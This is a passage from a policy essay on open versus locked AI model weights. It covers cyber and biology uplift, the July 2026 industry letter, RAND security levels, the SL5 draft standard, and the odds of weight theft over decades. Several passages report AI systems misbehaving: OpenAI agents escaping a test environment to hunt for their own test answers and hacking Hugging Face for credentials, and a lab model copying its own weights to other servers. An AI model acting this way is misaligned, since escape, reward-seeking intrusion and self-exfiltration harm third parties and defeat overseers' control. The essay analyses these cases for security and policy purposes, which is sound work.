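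It is also uncertain how much Anthropic was keeping from attackers. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the well-known security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) denied that Mythos Preview found flaws better than other models did, and criticized Anthropic for withholding the details. But finding flaws is only part of an attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, which takes many steps in the right order.

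### How long the head start lasted

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months. OpenAI was quicker, releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, five months after Glasswing began. AISI later tested that model and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards switched off, on a harder simulation with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models succeeded in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI has not yet published a result for Mythos Preview on this simulation, so the two companies' models are hard to compare directly. Still, Anthropic's lead over its closest rival probably lasted five months or less.

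A rival company that also restricts its model is a smaller danger than a file anyone can download. Kimi K3.1 Pro, published in November, trailed GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on two hacking tests. Both models are newer than Mythos Preview, so the scores don't show whether the public can now download a model as capable as that one. If it can't, defenders still have some of their buffer left.

Attackers did not seem to gain much at first. CyberScoop reported that AI played a limited part in the flaws attackers exploited in the first half of 2026, though Glasswing and similar programmes had run for only a few months of that period. By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, and attackers had exploited two of them.

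The US government's own attempt at delay was much shorter. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest models. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing for the website Lawfare, call the order the first American export control on an AI model rather than on chips. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, according to War on the Rocks, a defence-policy site.

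Glasswing supports the reply that even months matter. Firefox users are safer because Mozilla had the model early. But Glasswing also shows that a head start is most useful to organizations that already have engineers and can update their users automatically. Anthropic says that verifying and patching flaws, rather than finding them, now limits progress. Paying more people to review and repair open-source code would probably have done more for the public than another round of scans.

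### Defences that take years

Biological attacks are harder to defend against than software attacks, because a company can repair a browser in days but a vaccine or a network of disease monitors takes far longer. RAND (2026) proposed nine safeguards against AI-enabled biological attacks, including wider screening of the materials that attackers need, early warning of outbreaks, and systems for companies and governments to share signs of misuse. It expects some of them to take years to build and test, and several to lose their effect if the United States acts alone.

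If the buffer lasts only months, governments would have to start on these safeguards well before the dangerous ability appears. Early forecasts are therefore more useful for biology than for hacking, and false alarms are more expensive. The case for keeping weights secret longer is also strongest in biology, because governments could use each extra year to build safeguards. But an extra year doesn't help if they wait for an attack before they start.

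## The case for open release and wide access

Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan mainly expect a long-term lock to fail. Other critics think a lock would do harm even if it worked, because it would deprive defenders of good tools and leave a few companies and governments in control of the strongest AI systems.

A company can lock up a model's weights and still sell access to the model, as Anthropic does with Fable. But supporters of open release want people to be able to keep the weights, change them, and run them without anyone's permission.

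### The industry letter of July 2026

In July 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Reports followed that some American officials were considering banning US companies from using Chinese open models. Technology companies responded on 24 July with a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. PPC Land counted 77 signatories in the first few days, and Microsoft's copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 250. The signatories include Nvidia, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI, Mistral, Hugging Face and security companies such as CrowdStrike. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Axios called Anthropic the most prominent holdout.

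The signatories make three main claims:

- **Defence.** Attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability to detect attacks, simulate them and find weaknesses first.
- **Transparency.** Outside researchers can examine an open model, find its faults and develop safeguards, whereas a closed model can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect.
- **Competition.** Startups, universities and public institutions can build on an open model without paying frontier prices or depending on one supplier.

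Some advocates of open release accept that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they think prohibition is the wrong response, and that a few closed models would each be a single point of failure.

The transparency claim relies on a comparison with open-source software, which now runs most of the internet. Programmers can read software line by line, and when one fixes a fault, other users can get the fix through an update. Nobody can read trillions of weights that way. Researchers benefit from open models because they can run far more experiments on them than on closed ones. But if they find something dangerous, they can't repair the copies that people have already downloaded.

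The claim that open-weight models add to the economy is plausible, but nobody has measured it well. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found few studies of the effect and pointed instead to an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. They propose tiers of openness, with developers publishing a capable model only after showing that its risks can be managed.

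Companies on both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and many of the startups that signed the letter build on such models. Closed developers would gain from rules that slowed their free competitors. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, accused the leading closed companies of wanting the government to eliminate open-source competition. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) placed OpenAI among those companies two days before the letter came out, but OpenAI signed it.

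### The Hugging Face investigation

Supporters of open models often cite an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. In July 2026, AI agents broke into its systems through a malicious dataset, stole passwords and other credentials, and spread through several groups of its computers over a weekend. Hugging Face didn't know at the time that the agents ran on OpenAI's models, which had escaped a test environment and were trying to find the answers to their own tests.

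Hugging Face's investigators wanted AI to help them reconstruct an attack from a log of more than 17,000 actions. When they sent the attack commands to leading closed models, the companies' filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

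The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. They finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Because the model ran locally, the stolen credentials in the log never left Hugging Face's computers.

Sacks used the episode to argue that American models shouldn't refuse tasks that Chinese models perform. Hugging Face argued more narrowly that defenders should have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an attack, and added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

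The refusals came from filters, so Anthropic could have helped without publishing anything, for example by verifying Hugging Face's security team in advance and giving them a version with fewer restrictions. But verification only helps organizations that have applied before they need it, and a small company under attack may not have. Verification also wouldn't have kept the credentials on Hugging Face's own machines.

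The episode is weaker evidence for publishing the most dangerous models. GLM-5.2 was good enough to analyse the log, though it was probably less capable than the OpenAI models behind the attack, one of which OpenAI had not yet released. Defenders may need stronger models for other work, such as finding unknown flaws in their own software. Project Glasswing gave some of them that ability without publishing weights, but it reached only about 200 organizations.

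### The danger of a few permanent holders

Another argument is that if only a few organizations can run the strongest systems, they decide who may use them, for what, and at what price. They could also use the systems to gain political or military power over everyone else. Keeping the weights locked up for decades makes this worse, because a company or government that people trust in 2026 may have very different leaders in 2046, and by then outsiders may have no comparable system with which to resist.

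When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its software sent some requests to an older model. It told users about the switch unless their requests looked like distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. AI researchers objected, and two days after the release Anthropic apologized and made the switch visible. Even so, a company that controls the only copy of a model can change what users get without their knowing.

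The other example was the American order of 12 June, which led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos from everyone. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), Amazon had warned the White House of a way around Fable's safeguards. Because the order came soon after a public dispute over the military use of Claude, it raised suspicions that officials were punishing Anthropic. Foreign governments learned that Washington could cut off their access to American AI at any time.

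If a country's hospitals use a closed American model to read medical scans, they lose the service the day the US government withdraws access. Hospitals that run an open-weight model on their own servers can keep using the version they have, although they might lose access to newer models or chips. The Stimson Center expects some countries to choose Chinese AI for this reason, which would weaken American influence without making the weights any more secure.

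Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that a few dominant companies could shape the rules to keep out newcomers. Safety rules would be a convenient way to do it, because a large company can afford tests and legal advice that a startup can't. Critics therefore worry about keeping weights locked up even if everyone who proposes it is sincere.

The argument is strongest if weights can be kept locked up. But the Stimson Center cites an estimate that open models lag the frontier by six to nine months, and in June it expected a public equivalent of Mythos within a year. If that is right, Anthropic was never going to keep that ability to itself permanently, and the larger danger would come from the powers governments took in trying to preserve its control. The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but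 fears that less well-meaning companies will use it as a precedent.

Open weights also don't make countries equally powerful. A ministry with ten servers can run the same published model as a superpower with 100,000, but the superpower can run 10,000 times as many copies. It may also keep a better model to itself. Open release gives weaker countries a useful system that others can't switch off, but it doesn't stop the strongest ones from dominating.

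A supporter of locking up weights could instead try to limit the holders' power through outside auditors, courts, or an international body that includes countries without their own frontier models. These checks would have to last as long as the weights stayed locked up. If they failed, even after thirty years, a few people would control systems that nobody else could match. The critics' fear is therefore a reason to ask who supervises the holders, as well as how well they guard the weights.

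### Amodei's reply

Anthropic published Dario Amodei's reply to the letter on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous abilities are a public good.

Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, builds stronger AI than the United States and uses it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. Publishing weights has little to do with this fear, because he thinks the most dangerous model may be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security services. Like the critics of closed AI, he worries about concentrated power, but he has a different holder of that power in mind.

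His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have bad aims. He thinks open models may be riskier here, since their developers can't easily add safeguards, monitor use or withdraw the weights. But banning legitimate American businesses from using them wouldn't help, because terrorists are unlikely to be among those businesses.

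Amodei supports three measures instead. He wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. He also wants action against industrial-scale distillation, which he thinks lets Chinese developers get within a few months of the American frontier. Finally, he wants mandatory pre-release safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. These would cover hacking, biology and whether the model's aims match its developer's, with an exemption for weaker models from startups and universities. The tests would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might agree because it would also suffer from an AI-made pathogen.

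Amodei agrees with the letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, for some uses, strengthen competition. He rejects the claims that open models necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. As a counterexample, he argues that a capable enough model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American covid vaccine programme, which was exceptionally fast for vaccine development. The virus still spread around the world before most people could get a dose.

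This reply is stronger for biology than for hacking, where software fixes can reach users within days. Wide access may still help biological defence in the long run, because the same knowledge helps researchers design vaccines and tests.

Amodei does not say what should happen to a model that fails its test. If the developer may not publish it, the model stays locked up, possibly until defences improve. The law firm Mishcon de Reya replied that his concerns about hacking are credible, but that restricted access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated actors. It wants rules based on capability rather than on openness alone, which is close to Amodei's position.

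### How much models help novices

The danger of publishing a model depends partly on how much it helps someone with no training. Models already look alarming on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 difficult questions about what has gone wrong in virus experiments. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, experts scored 22% on average, novices with AI scored 28%, and the newest models working alone scored 55% to 61%. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) found that on a wider set of computer-based tasks, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet.

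Laboratory work also takes manual skill. The largest test of this is a randomized trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of laboratory experience in the relevant methods. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants then spent eight weeks in an equipped laboratory with no instruction beyond safety training.

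The core sequence of tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic code. Participants had to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a virus that is not known to cause disease. The researchers switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, which made the models more like open models with their safeguards removed.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
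|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference in the core sequence could easily be chance. The AI group did get further through the work, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, which would mean 14 people in 100 succeeding instead of 10. The plausible range was from 0.74 times, a slight hindrance, to 2.62 times.

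Participants said YouTube helped them more than any single AI model. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials. The result surprised forecasters, who had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to finish the core sequence. The result is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make ordinary novices competent at building viruses, and supporters of open release can fairly use it to argue that publishing those models did little to increase the danger.

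The trial is much weaker evidence about 2026. So few people finished in either group that it could have missed a large effect. The researchers calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The models were also old by late 2026 standards. Most participants' work relied on systems such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 arrived only partway through.

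On 6 November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) reported on participants' conversations with the models in the same trial. It found that the 2025 models frequently gave wrong advice and that 2026 models give more accurate advice. Many people had attributed the lack of uplift to missing hands-on skill, which a better chatbot would not supply. If bad advice was part of the problem, newer models may help novices more, though only another laboratory trial could show how much.

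Even a large effect in the laboratory would not translate directly into attacks. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which a terrorist would have to obtain, and split the work into separate tasks. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a future trial found that AI made success five times as likely, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. However, Hong and colleagues tested only novices. People with some training may gain more from AI, because they can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question.

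A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, proposed running such trials about every six months. Companies could keep releasing models between trials and tighten the safeguards if the next trial revealed a problem. He warned that this works only for releases that a company can reverse. The publisher of an open-weight model can't recall the copies, so the trial would have to come before release. The completed trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run, and four new frontier models came out while the participants were working.

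## Can a few organizations keep their weights from being stolen for decades?

A company that never publishes a dangerous model still has to stop others from stealing its weights. RAND interviewed about thirty specialists from governments, security firms and AI companies for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which lists 38 ways an attacker could do this.

Attackers have already used most of these methods against other kinds of targets. Four of the list's nine categories concern ordinary computer security: running unauthorized code, using stolen passwords and other credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five are eavesdropping on isolated equipment, physical intrusion, tampering through suppliers, recruiting or coercing people, and attacks particular to AI.

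A company has to cover all nine, because extra spending on one does nothing for the others. A laboratory with excellent software security can still lose its weights if a technician takes a bribe.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their money, skill and access, and defined a security level to match each class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it takes |
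|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try everyone at once | Regular software updates, a second login step, a modern cloud provider |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, with a log of every sensitive use |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access, a restricted program for using the weights, two independent layers of defence |
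| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies, which can run more than 100 a year | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

An independent layer still holds when the others have failed. If each independent layer had an even chance of stopping a given attack, two layers would stop three attacks in four, and eight would stop 255 in 256. Real layers are less independent, because a trusted employee may already be past several of them. The specialists generally agreed that insiders were a major risk, and RAND's measures against them only start at SL3.

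RAND judged that eight of the 38 methods are probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but feasible for states. The specialists agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain but disagreed on the basics of the top two levels. Some thought SL3 measures would keep out everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. RAND itself judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that off-the-shelf products couldn't protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

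RAND also mostly assumed that the thief is foreign. A company has a much harder time protecting its weights if its own country's intelligence services are willing to act against it, since they can use legal powers and physical force. Over several decades, any country might come to have a government that would do this.

AI companies don't publish which security level they have reached. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much lower. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with the laboratories' security staff, so she is better placed to guess than most people. Her guess is from May 2025, and the companies have had eighteen months to improve. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that companies'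 security commitments were uneven and that data centres might not withstand the strongest attackers.

SL3 is the most important level for terrorism because RAND puts well-funded terrorist groups among the attackers SL3 should stop. Hendrycks and colleagues call for roughly that level of security. A company with solid SL3 security could plausibly stop terrorists from stealing its weights directly, but not a state, which might later lose control of its stolen copy.

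### What SL5 would involve

The SL5 Task Force wants laboratories to be able to reach the top security level, SL5, by 2028 or 2029. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted the parts that need years of preparation, such as buildings and chips. They plan for an attacker with about 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of anything public, and with up to $1 billion and several years to spend on one target.

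The draft puts all work on protected models on a network with no connection to the outside world. That network contains smaller sealed areas called weight enclaves, the only places where a computer can read the weights directly. Each enclave must fit in a single building. Enclaves may run only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, so engineers run experiments in the less restricted part of the network.

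Each enclave's boundary also physically limits how much data can leave per second, which should protect the weights even if everything else fails. Extracting the 1.4-terabyte compressed file of Kimi K3.1 Pro would take more than four years at 10 kilobytes per second, but about 16 days at one megabyte per second. Thiergart and colleagues leave the exact limit to be worked out.

A low limit on outgoing data is practical if only the company's own staff use the model, but it conflicts with selling the model to the public. A 1,000-token answer is about 4 kilobytes of text, so a service that gives a billion answers a day sends out about 4 terabytes, nearly three times the size of the weight file. RAND's specialists disagreed about such limits. Some called them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they wouldn't work and would badly harm legitimate use. Both views could be right, the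 first for models used only by staff and the second for models sold to the public.

The rooms have to be windowless and shielded, so that nobody outside can pick up sound or radio signals from the equipment. Wireless devices are not allowed inside. People enter one at a time through a pair of interlocking doors, and at least two authorized people must be present at all times. The company sorts its staff into five levels of sensitivity, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at each higher level. Two people must approve any operation on the weights, and at least one must be from the top level.

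The main drawback is slower work. Researchers would do much of their work in sealed rooms and wait for tests and signatures before running code on the weights. Training one model across several sites might become impossible, because large amounts of data could move between enclaves only on encrypted disks. One idea in the draft is to carry a day's worth of updates between sites by hand. In her talk, Thiergart said that the strict separation of information usual in American secret programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that government clearances take too long. The laboratories also depend on many foreign researchers, who would struggle to get clearances, and few engineers want to move to a remote site.

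Companies may not accept these costs while their competitors don't. The Task Force tries to get around this by asking companies to prepare first. A laboratory that already had the right buildings and chips could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. But six months could be too long if it decided only after a rival had shown interest in its weights.

Several parts of the design are still unproven. Thiergart and colleagues list three open questions with large consequences:

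- whether a private company can check its staff well enough without government help;
- whether anyone can reliably detect training data or documents that an attacker has written to corrupt a model;
- whether encryption can protect a long-distance link against the strongest states.

Current AI chips also fall short. The draft calls for chips that keep the weights encrypted everywhere except inside the chip, even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely partly on the computer's main processor for this, and chipmakers' security guarantees generally don't cover attackers who can physically handle the hardware. New protections take years to design into a chip, so companies have to ask for them well before they need them.

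SL5 as drafted covers developing, training and internal use of a model. In 2025 Thiergart considered it an open question whether a company could run a model for anyone at all under SL5, and RAND thought serving customers at that level needed more research. So a company that wanted the strongest protection for a dangerous model would probably have to stop selling access to it, at least for a time.

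### The record so far

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The nearest cases are leaks by people who already had the weights, such as the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA. In a Reuters story from the autumn of 2026, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Alper wrote that few cases of weight theft are known.

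Reuters reported that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, whose district is in Silicon Valley, had written to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights, and for details of their defences. He warned that a hostile group with the weights of an advanced model could endanger all of humanity, and that a theft by China could immediately wipe out the American lead. None of the companies had commented when Reuters published the story.

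Republican senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley had asked nine companies similar questions in the spring. According to *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), they asked whether the companies could robustly protect their weights from Chinese spies, how many people had access, and whether the companies would tell the government about a theft. The last question suggests that Congress can't assume it would hear of one.

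People have stolen other things from AI companies. The senators' letter cites the case of a former Google employee whom a jury convicted earlier in 2026 of stealing proprietary information about Google's AI work. Thiergart earlier described what seems to be the same case, in which an engineer left with more than 500 documents.

In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, and prosecutors accused him of hiding a thumb-sized recorder in an executive conference room. The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* reports that OpenAI found the device about two days after he allegedly installed it. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly taken weights, source code or customer data. If the accusation is true, an engineer who had worked at OpenAI for more than a year was spying on its leaders, and the company caught him because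 the recorder was sticking out of a television.

The lack of known weight thefts is weak evidence that the weights are safe, partly because the record is short. Suppose five companies have each held weights worth stealing for about three years, or 15 company-years in total. If each company had a 5% chance of having its weights stolen in any year, and every theft became public, there would still be a 46% chance of no thefts so far (0.95^15). At the usual 5% significance level, a record with no thefts would rule out only yearly risks above about 18%.

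The public does not hear about every loss. RAND reports that most intrusions by well-resourced groups go on for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national-security experts it interviewed said the public never learned of the great majority of state operations they knew about. A state that had stolen weights would want to keep the theft secret to protect its source and its advantage. The company might not know about the theft, and if it did, concern about customers and investors would give it reason to stay quiet.

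Suppose only one theft in five becomes public. A company with a 5% yearly risk of theft would then have a 1% chance each year of a publicly known theft, and a clean record over 15 company-years would be 86% likely. If the yearly risk were 0.1%, a clean record would be 99.7% likely. A clean record is only about 1.16 times as likely under the lower risk, so it is weak evidence that the risk is low.

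### State hacking tools that got out

Secrets that people have guarded for longer than model weights give a better idea of what a determined attacker can do. RAND lists several organizations that spent heavily on security and still suffered severe breaches, including Google, Microsoft, the Iranian nuclear programme and American intelligence agencies.

Hacking tools are probably the closest comparison, because they are also files that work for whoever has a copy. In 2016 and 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published tools from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency. In March 2017 WikiLeaks published documents about the CIA's hacking tools. Within months, other attackers had built one of the NSA's tools into two destructive programs, WannaCry and NotPetya. According to RAND, WannaCry infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, and NotPetya caused more than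 $10 billion in damage.

The NSA and the CIA vet their staff more thoroughly than any AI company and have decades of experience keeping secrets. Suppose that by 2017 each had held valuable hacking tools for 25 years. Two losses in those 50 agency-years is a rate of about 4% per agency per year. At that rate, five holders would have less than a 2% chance of going twenty years without a loss.

The 4% is very rough, and it may be too high or too low for model weights. The agencies had to use their tools on other people's networks, whereas a model can stay in one building. Limits on outgoing data would also have done little to protect hacking tools, which are tiny compared with a weights file of several terabytes. The sample is also biased toward secrets that got out, because people remember those and nobody can count the ones that didn't. But the agencies may have had unannounced losses.

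The government's best-protected files also tend to be ones that few people need. But an AI company makes money from its weights only by running them all day on thousands of chips, with engineers constantly changing the software around them. Some of RAND's specialists said the weights can't be secure unless access is cut to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a deep cut was neither feasible nor necessary.

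### Stronger attackers and stronger defenders

RAND scored what each class of attacker could do as of 2024. Since then, AI has made some skills that were once limited to states much easier to acquire. In May 2025, Thiergart pointed out that somebody had just used o3, an OpenAI model, to find an unknown flaw in the core of the Linux operating system. Few people had expected a model to do that so soon.

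Models anyone can download are now far ahead of o3. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, describes the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai). In September, five months after Project Glasswing began, an American developer reported that the model could build complete working attacks on its own at a level comparable to Claude Mythos Preview. A US government standards agency called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. The committee says anyone can remove the model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

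This blurs the boundaries between RAND's attacker classes. A criminal group that once had to buy undisclosed flaws, or wait for somebody to publish them, can now use a model to search for them. A company that reached SL3 in 2024 and then stopped improving its security might no longer keep such a group out. Keeping a file equally well protected for fifty years therefore means rebuilding its protection many times.

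Defenders have the same tools and, in one respect, an easier job. The weight enclave is meant to contain as little software as possible, and its owner chooses every piece. A company can have its best model search that code for flaws before any attacker sees it, and fix them the same day. Glasswing's best results came under similar conditions. AI can also read more records of staff and computer activity than any human team could. OpenAI says its internal models helped it trace the hidden recorder to the engineer.

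Defenders probably have the advantage in the software inside the enclave, but attackers probably have it against ordinary office computers, suppliers and staff. Using AI to patch software doesn't stop a foreign government from coercing an employee by threatening their family. A company might reduce that risk by having AI do more of the work on the weights, so that fewer people need access.

But a company's own AI systems are also potential insiders, as developers learned in the summer of 2026 when their agents left their test environments. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, calling it one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified.

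The Hugging Face attack shows that a leading company misjudged how well it had contained its own models, although it was not an attempt to steal weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a laboratory study in which a model, given the opportunity, copied what it took to be its own code and weights to new servers. Models at the time couldn't reliably do the other things needed to keep running outside the lab, such as passing identity checks to rent computers.

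Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to copy its own weights out as a kind of insider threat, and think most defences against spies would work against it too. Their first draft has no measures aimed specifically at it. Thiergart doesn't think any system can indefinitely contain an AI much more capable than people, although strong containment would buy time to find a better solution. A supporter of locking weights up permanently could answer that the models most useful to terrorists need not be that capable, and that weaker models are easier to contain.

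### The odds over fifty years

If each holder has the same chance p of losing its weights in any year, and losses are independent, the chance that none of n holders loses its weights over T years is (1 − p)^(nT). The table gives this chance for five holders.

| Yearly chance of loss per holder | No loss in 10 years | No loss in 20 years | No loss in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 0.6% | almost 0% |
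| 1% | 61% | 37% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 78% |

For a 90% chance that none of the five has its weights stolen in fifty years, each would need a yearly theft risk of about 1 in 2,400. AI companies haven't existed long enough for their records to show that the risk is that low. Engineers who certify aircraft or reactors face the same problem and solve it by testing each part separately, but a spy looks for combinations of parts that nobody tested.

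People who argue about "state-proof" security sometimes define it as an 80 to 90% chance of holding out for two years against a top-priority Chinese operation. Some security engineers think even this is impossible for a file in daily use. If one company achieved it and faced such an operation continuously, its chance of lasting twenty years would be 11 to 35% (0.8^10 to 0.9^10).

States can't run many operations of that size, so a company might face only one every ten years. Its chance of keeping its weights through two operations in twenty years would be 64 to 81%. Five such companies would face ten operations in total, and the chance that none of them loses its weights would be back to 11 to 35%. Having fewer holders therefore helps, if the remaining ones don't each attract more attempts.

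The formula treats theft by a careful state the same as theft by a terrorist, although the state may never hurt anyone with the weights. Suppose we care only about the weights reaching terrorists, and each of five companies has a 0.1% chance per year of letting that happen. The chance of keeping the weights from terrorists for fifty years is then 78%. If a rival state secretly copies the weights in the tenth year and guards them less well, with a 1% chance per year of losing them to terrorists, the chance falls to 52%. Preventing theft by states therefore matters even to someone who worries only about terrorists, because terrorists could also get the weights from any state that has stolen them.

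Losses are not fully independent, because the holders buy the same chips, rent from the same cloud companies and run much of the same software. Shared weaknesses make losses more likely to happen together, which also makes it more likely that none happen at all. If all five companies could only lose their weights at the same moment, a 1% yearly risk would give a 60% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 8% if their losses were independent. This isn't a good reason to share equipment, because a flaw that exposes five companies at once is worth far more to an attacker than a flaw that exposes one, so the 1% would probably rise.

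Uncertainty about the true risk also changes the odds. Someone who thinks risks of 1% and 0.1% are equally likely should average the two results, 8% and 78%, to get 43%. Using the average risk of 0.55% in the formula gives only 25%, which is too pessimistic.

Risk also changes over time. If each of the five companies started with a 1% annual risk of theft and halved it every ten years, there would be a 38% chance that none of them had its weights stolen in fifty years. That chance would hardly fall afterward, however long they continued, because so little risk would remain. If the risk instead doubled every ten years, the chance of all five lasting fifty years would be practically zero. Weights can therefore stay secure indefinitely only if security keeps improving faster than attackers do, and the most dangerous years are the early ones, when the laboratories are furthest from SL5.

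Old weights also become less valuable. By 2046, a spy agency may have no use for a model from 2026 if it can build a better one itself. A terrorist group might still want it, so SL3 is again the level to maintain over the long run. The holder can also make an old model much harder to steal than a new one by taking it out of use. The weights can then be kept encrypted and offline, with the key divided among several people, and few of the 38 methods would help a thief.

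A company could also delete a retired model and every backup. Nobody could then steal the model from the company, but the company couldn't use it for research or defence. Deletion wouldn't remove copies stolen earlier, and a company that never detected a theft wouldn't know those copies existed.

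## What a single release or leak changes for good

A company can permanently delete a model only while it knows where every copy is. After a public release, nobody knows that, so a developer who regrets publishing a model can't undo the release.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users too much and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI put the previous version back on its servers, which fixed the problem for every user. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it has published. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares the two cases and reports that people download gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If somebody found a serious fault in that model, OpenAI could offer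 a better version, but anyone who preferred the old one could keep it.

Legal terms don't help much either. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open models, and Özcan and colleagues note allegations that the Chinese military used them anyway. To enforce a licence, a developer must first find out who is breaking it, and a model running on someone's own machine sends nothing back to its maker. People also modify, rename and republish models. Researchers are developing tests that use a model's weights to identify which earlier model it came from. These tests may help investigators trace a dangerous copy, but not remove it.

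### Public release and secret theft

A public release makes the model available to everyone, including terrorists. A state that secretly steals the weights adds only one holder, and it has good reasons to guard its copy. Publishing the weights would reveal the theft, give up the state's advantage, and arm its enemies.

In the earlier example, five holders together had about a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe over twenty years. A sixth, equally careful holder would raise that to about 1.2%, while a release that let 5,000 groups run the model would make a catastrophe almost certain.

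In the example, the thief is no more dangerous than the original holders, but a government may steal a model to use it against its rivals. Someone who mainly fears a hostile government would therefore count the theft as a disaster even if the file never spread further. Defenders may also never learn of a theft, whereas after a release they can download the model, test it and prepare for what it can do.

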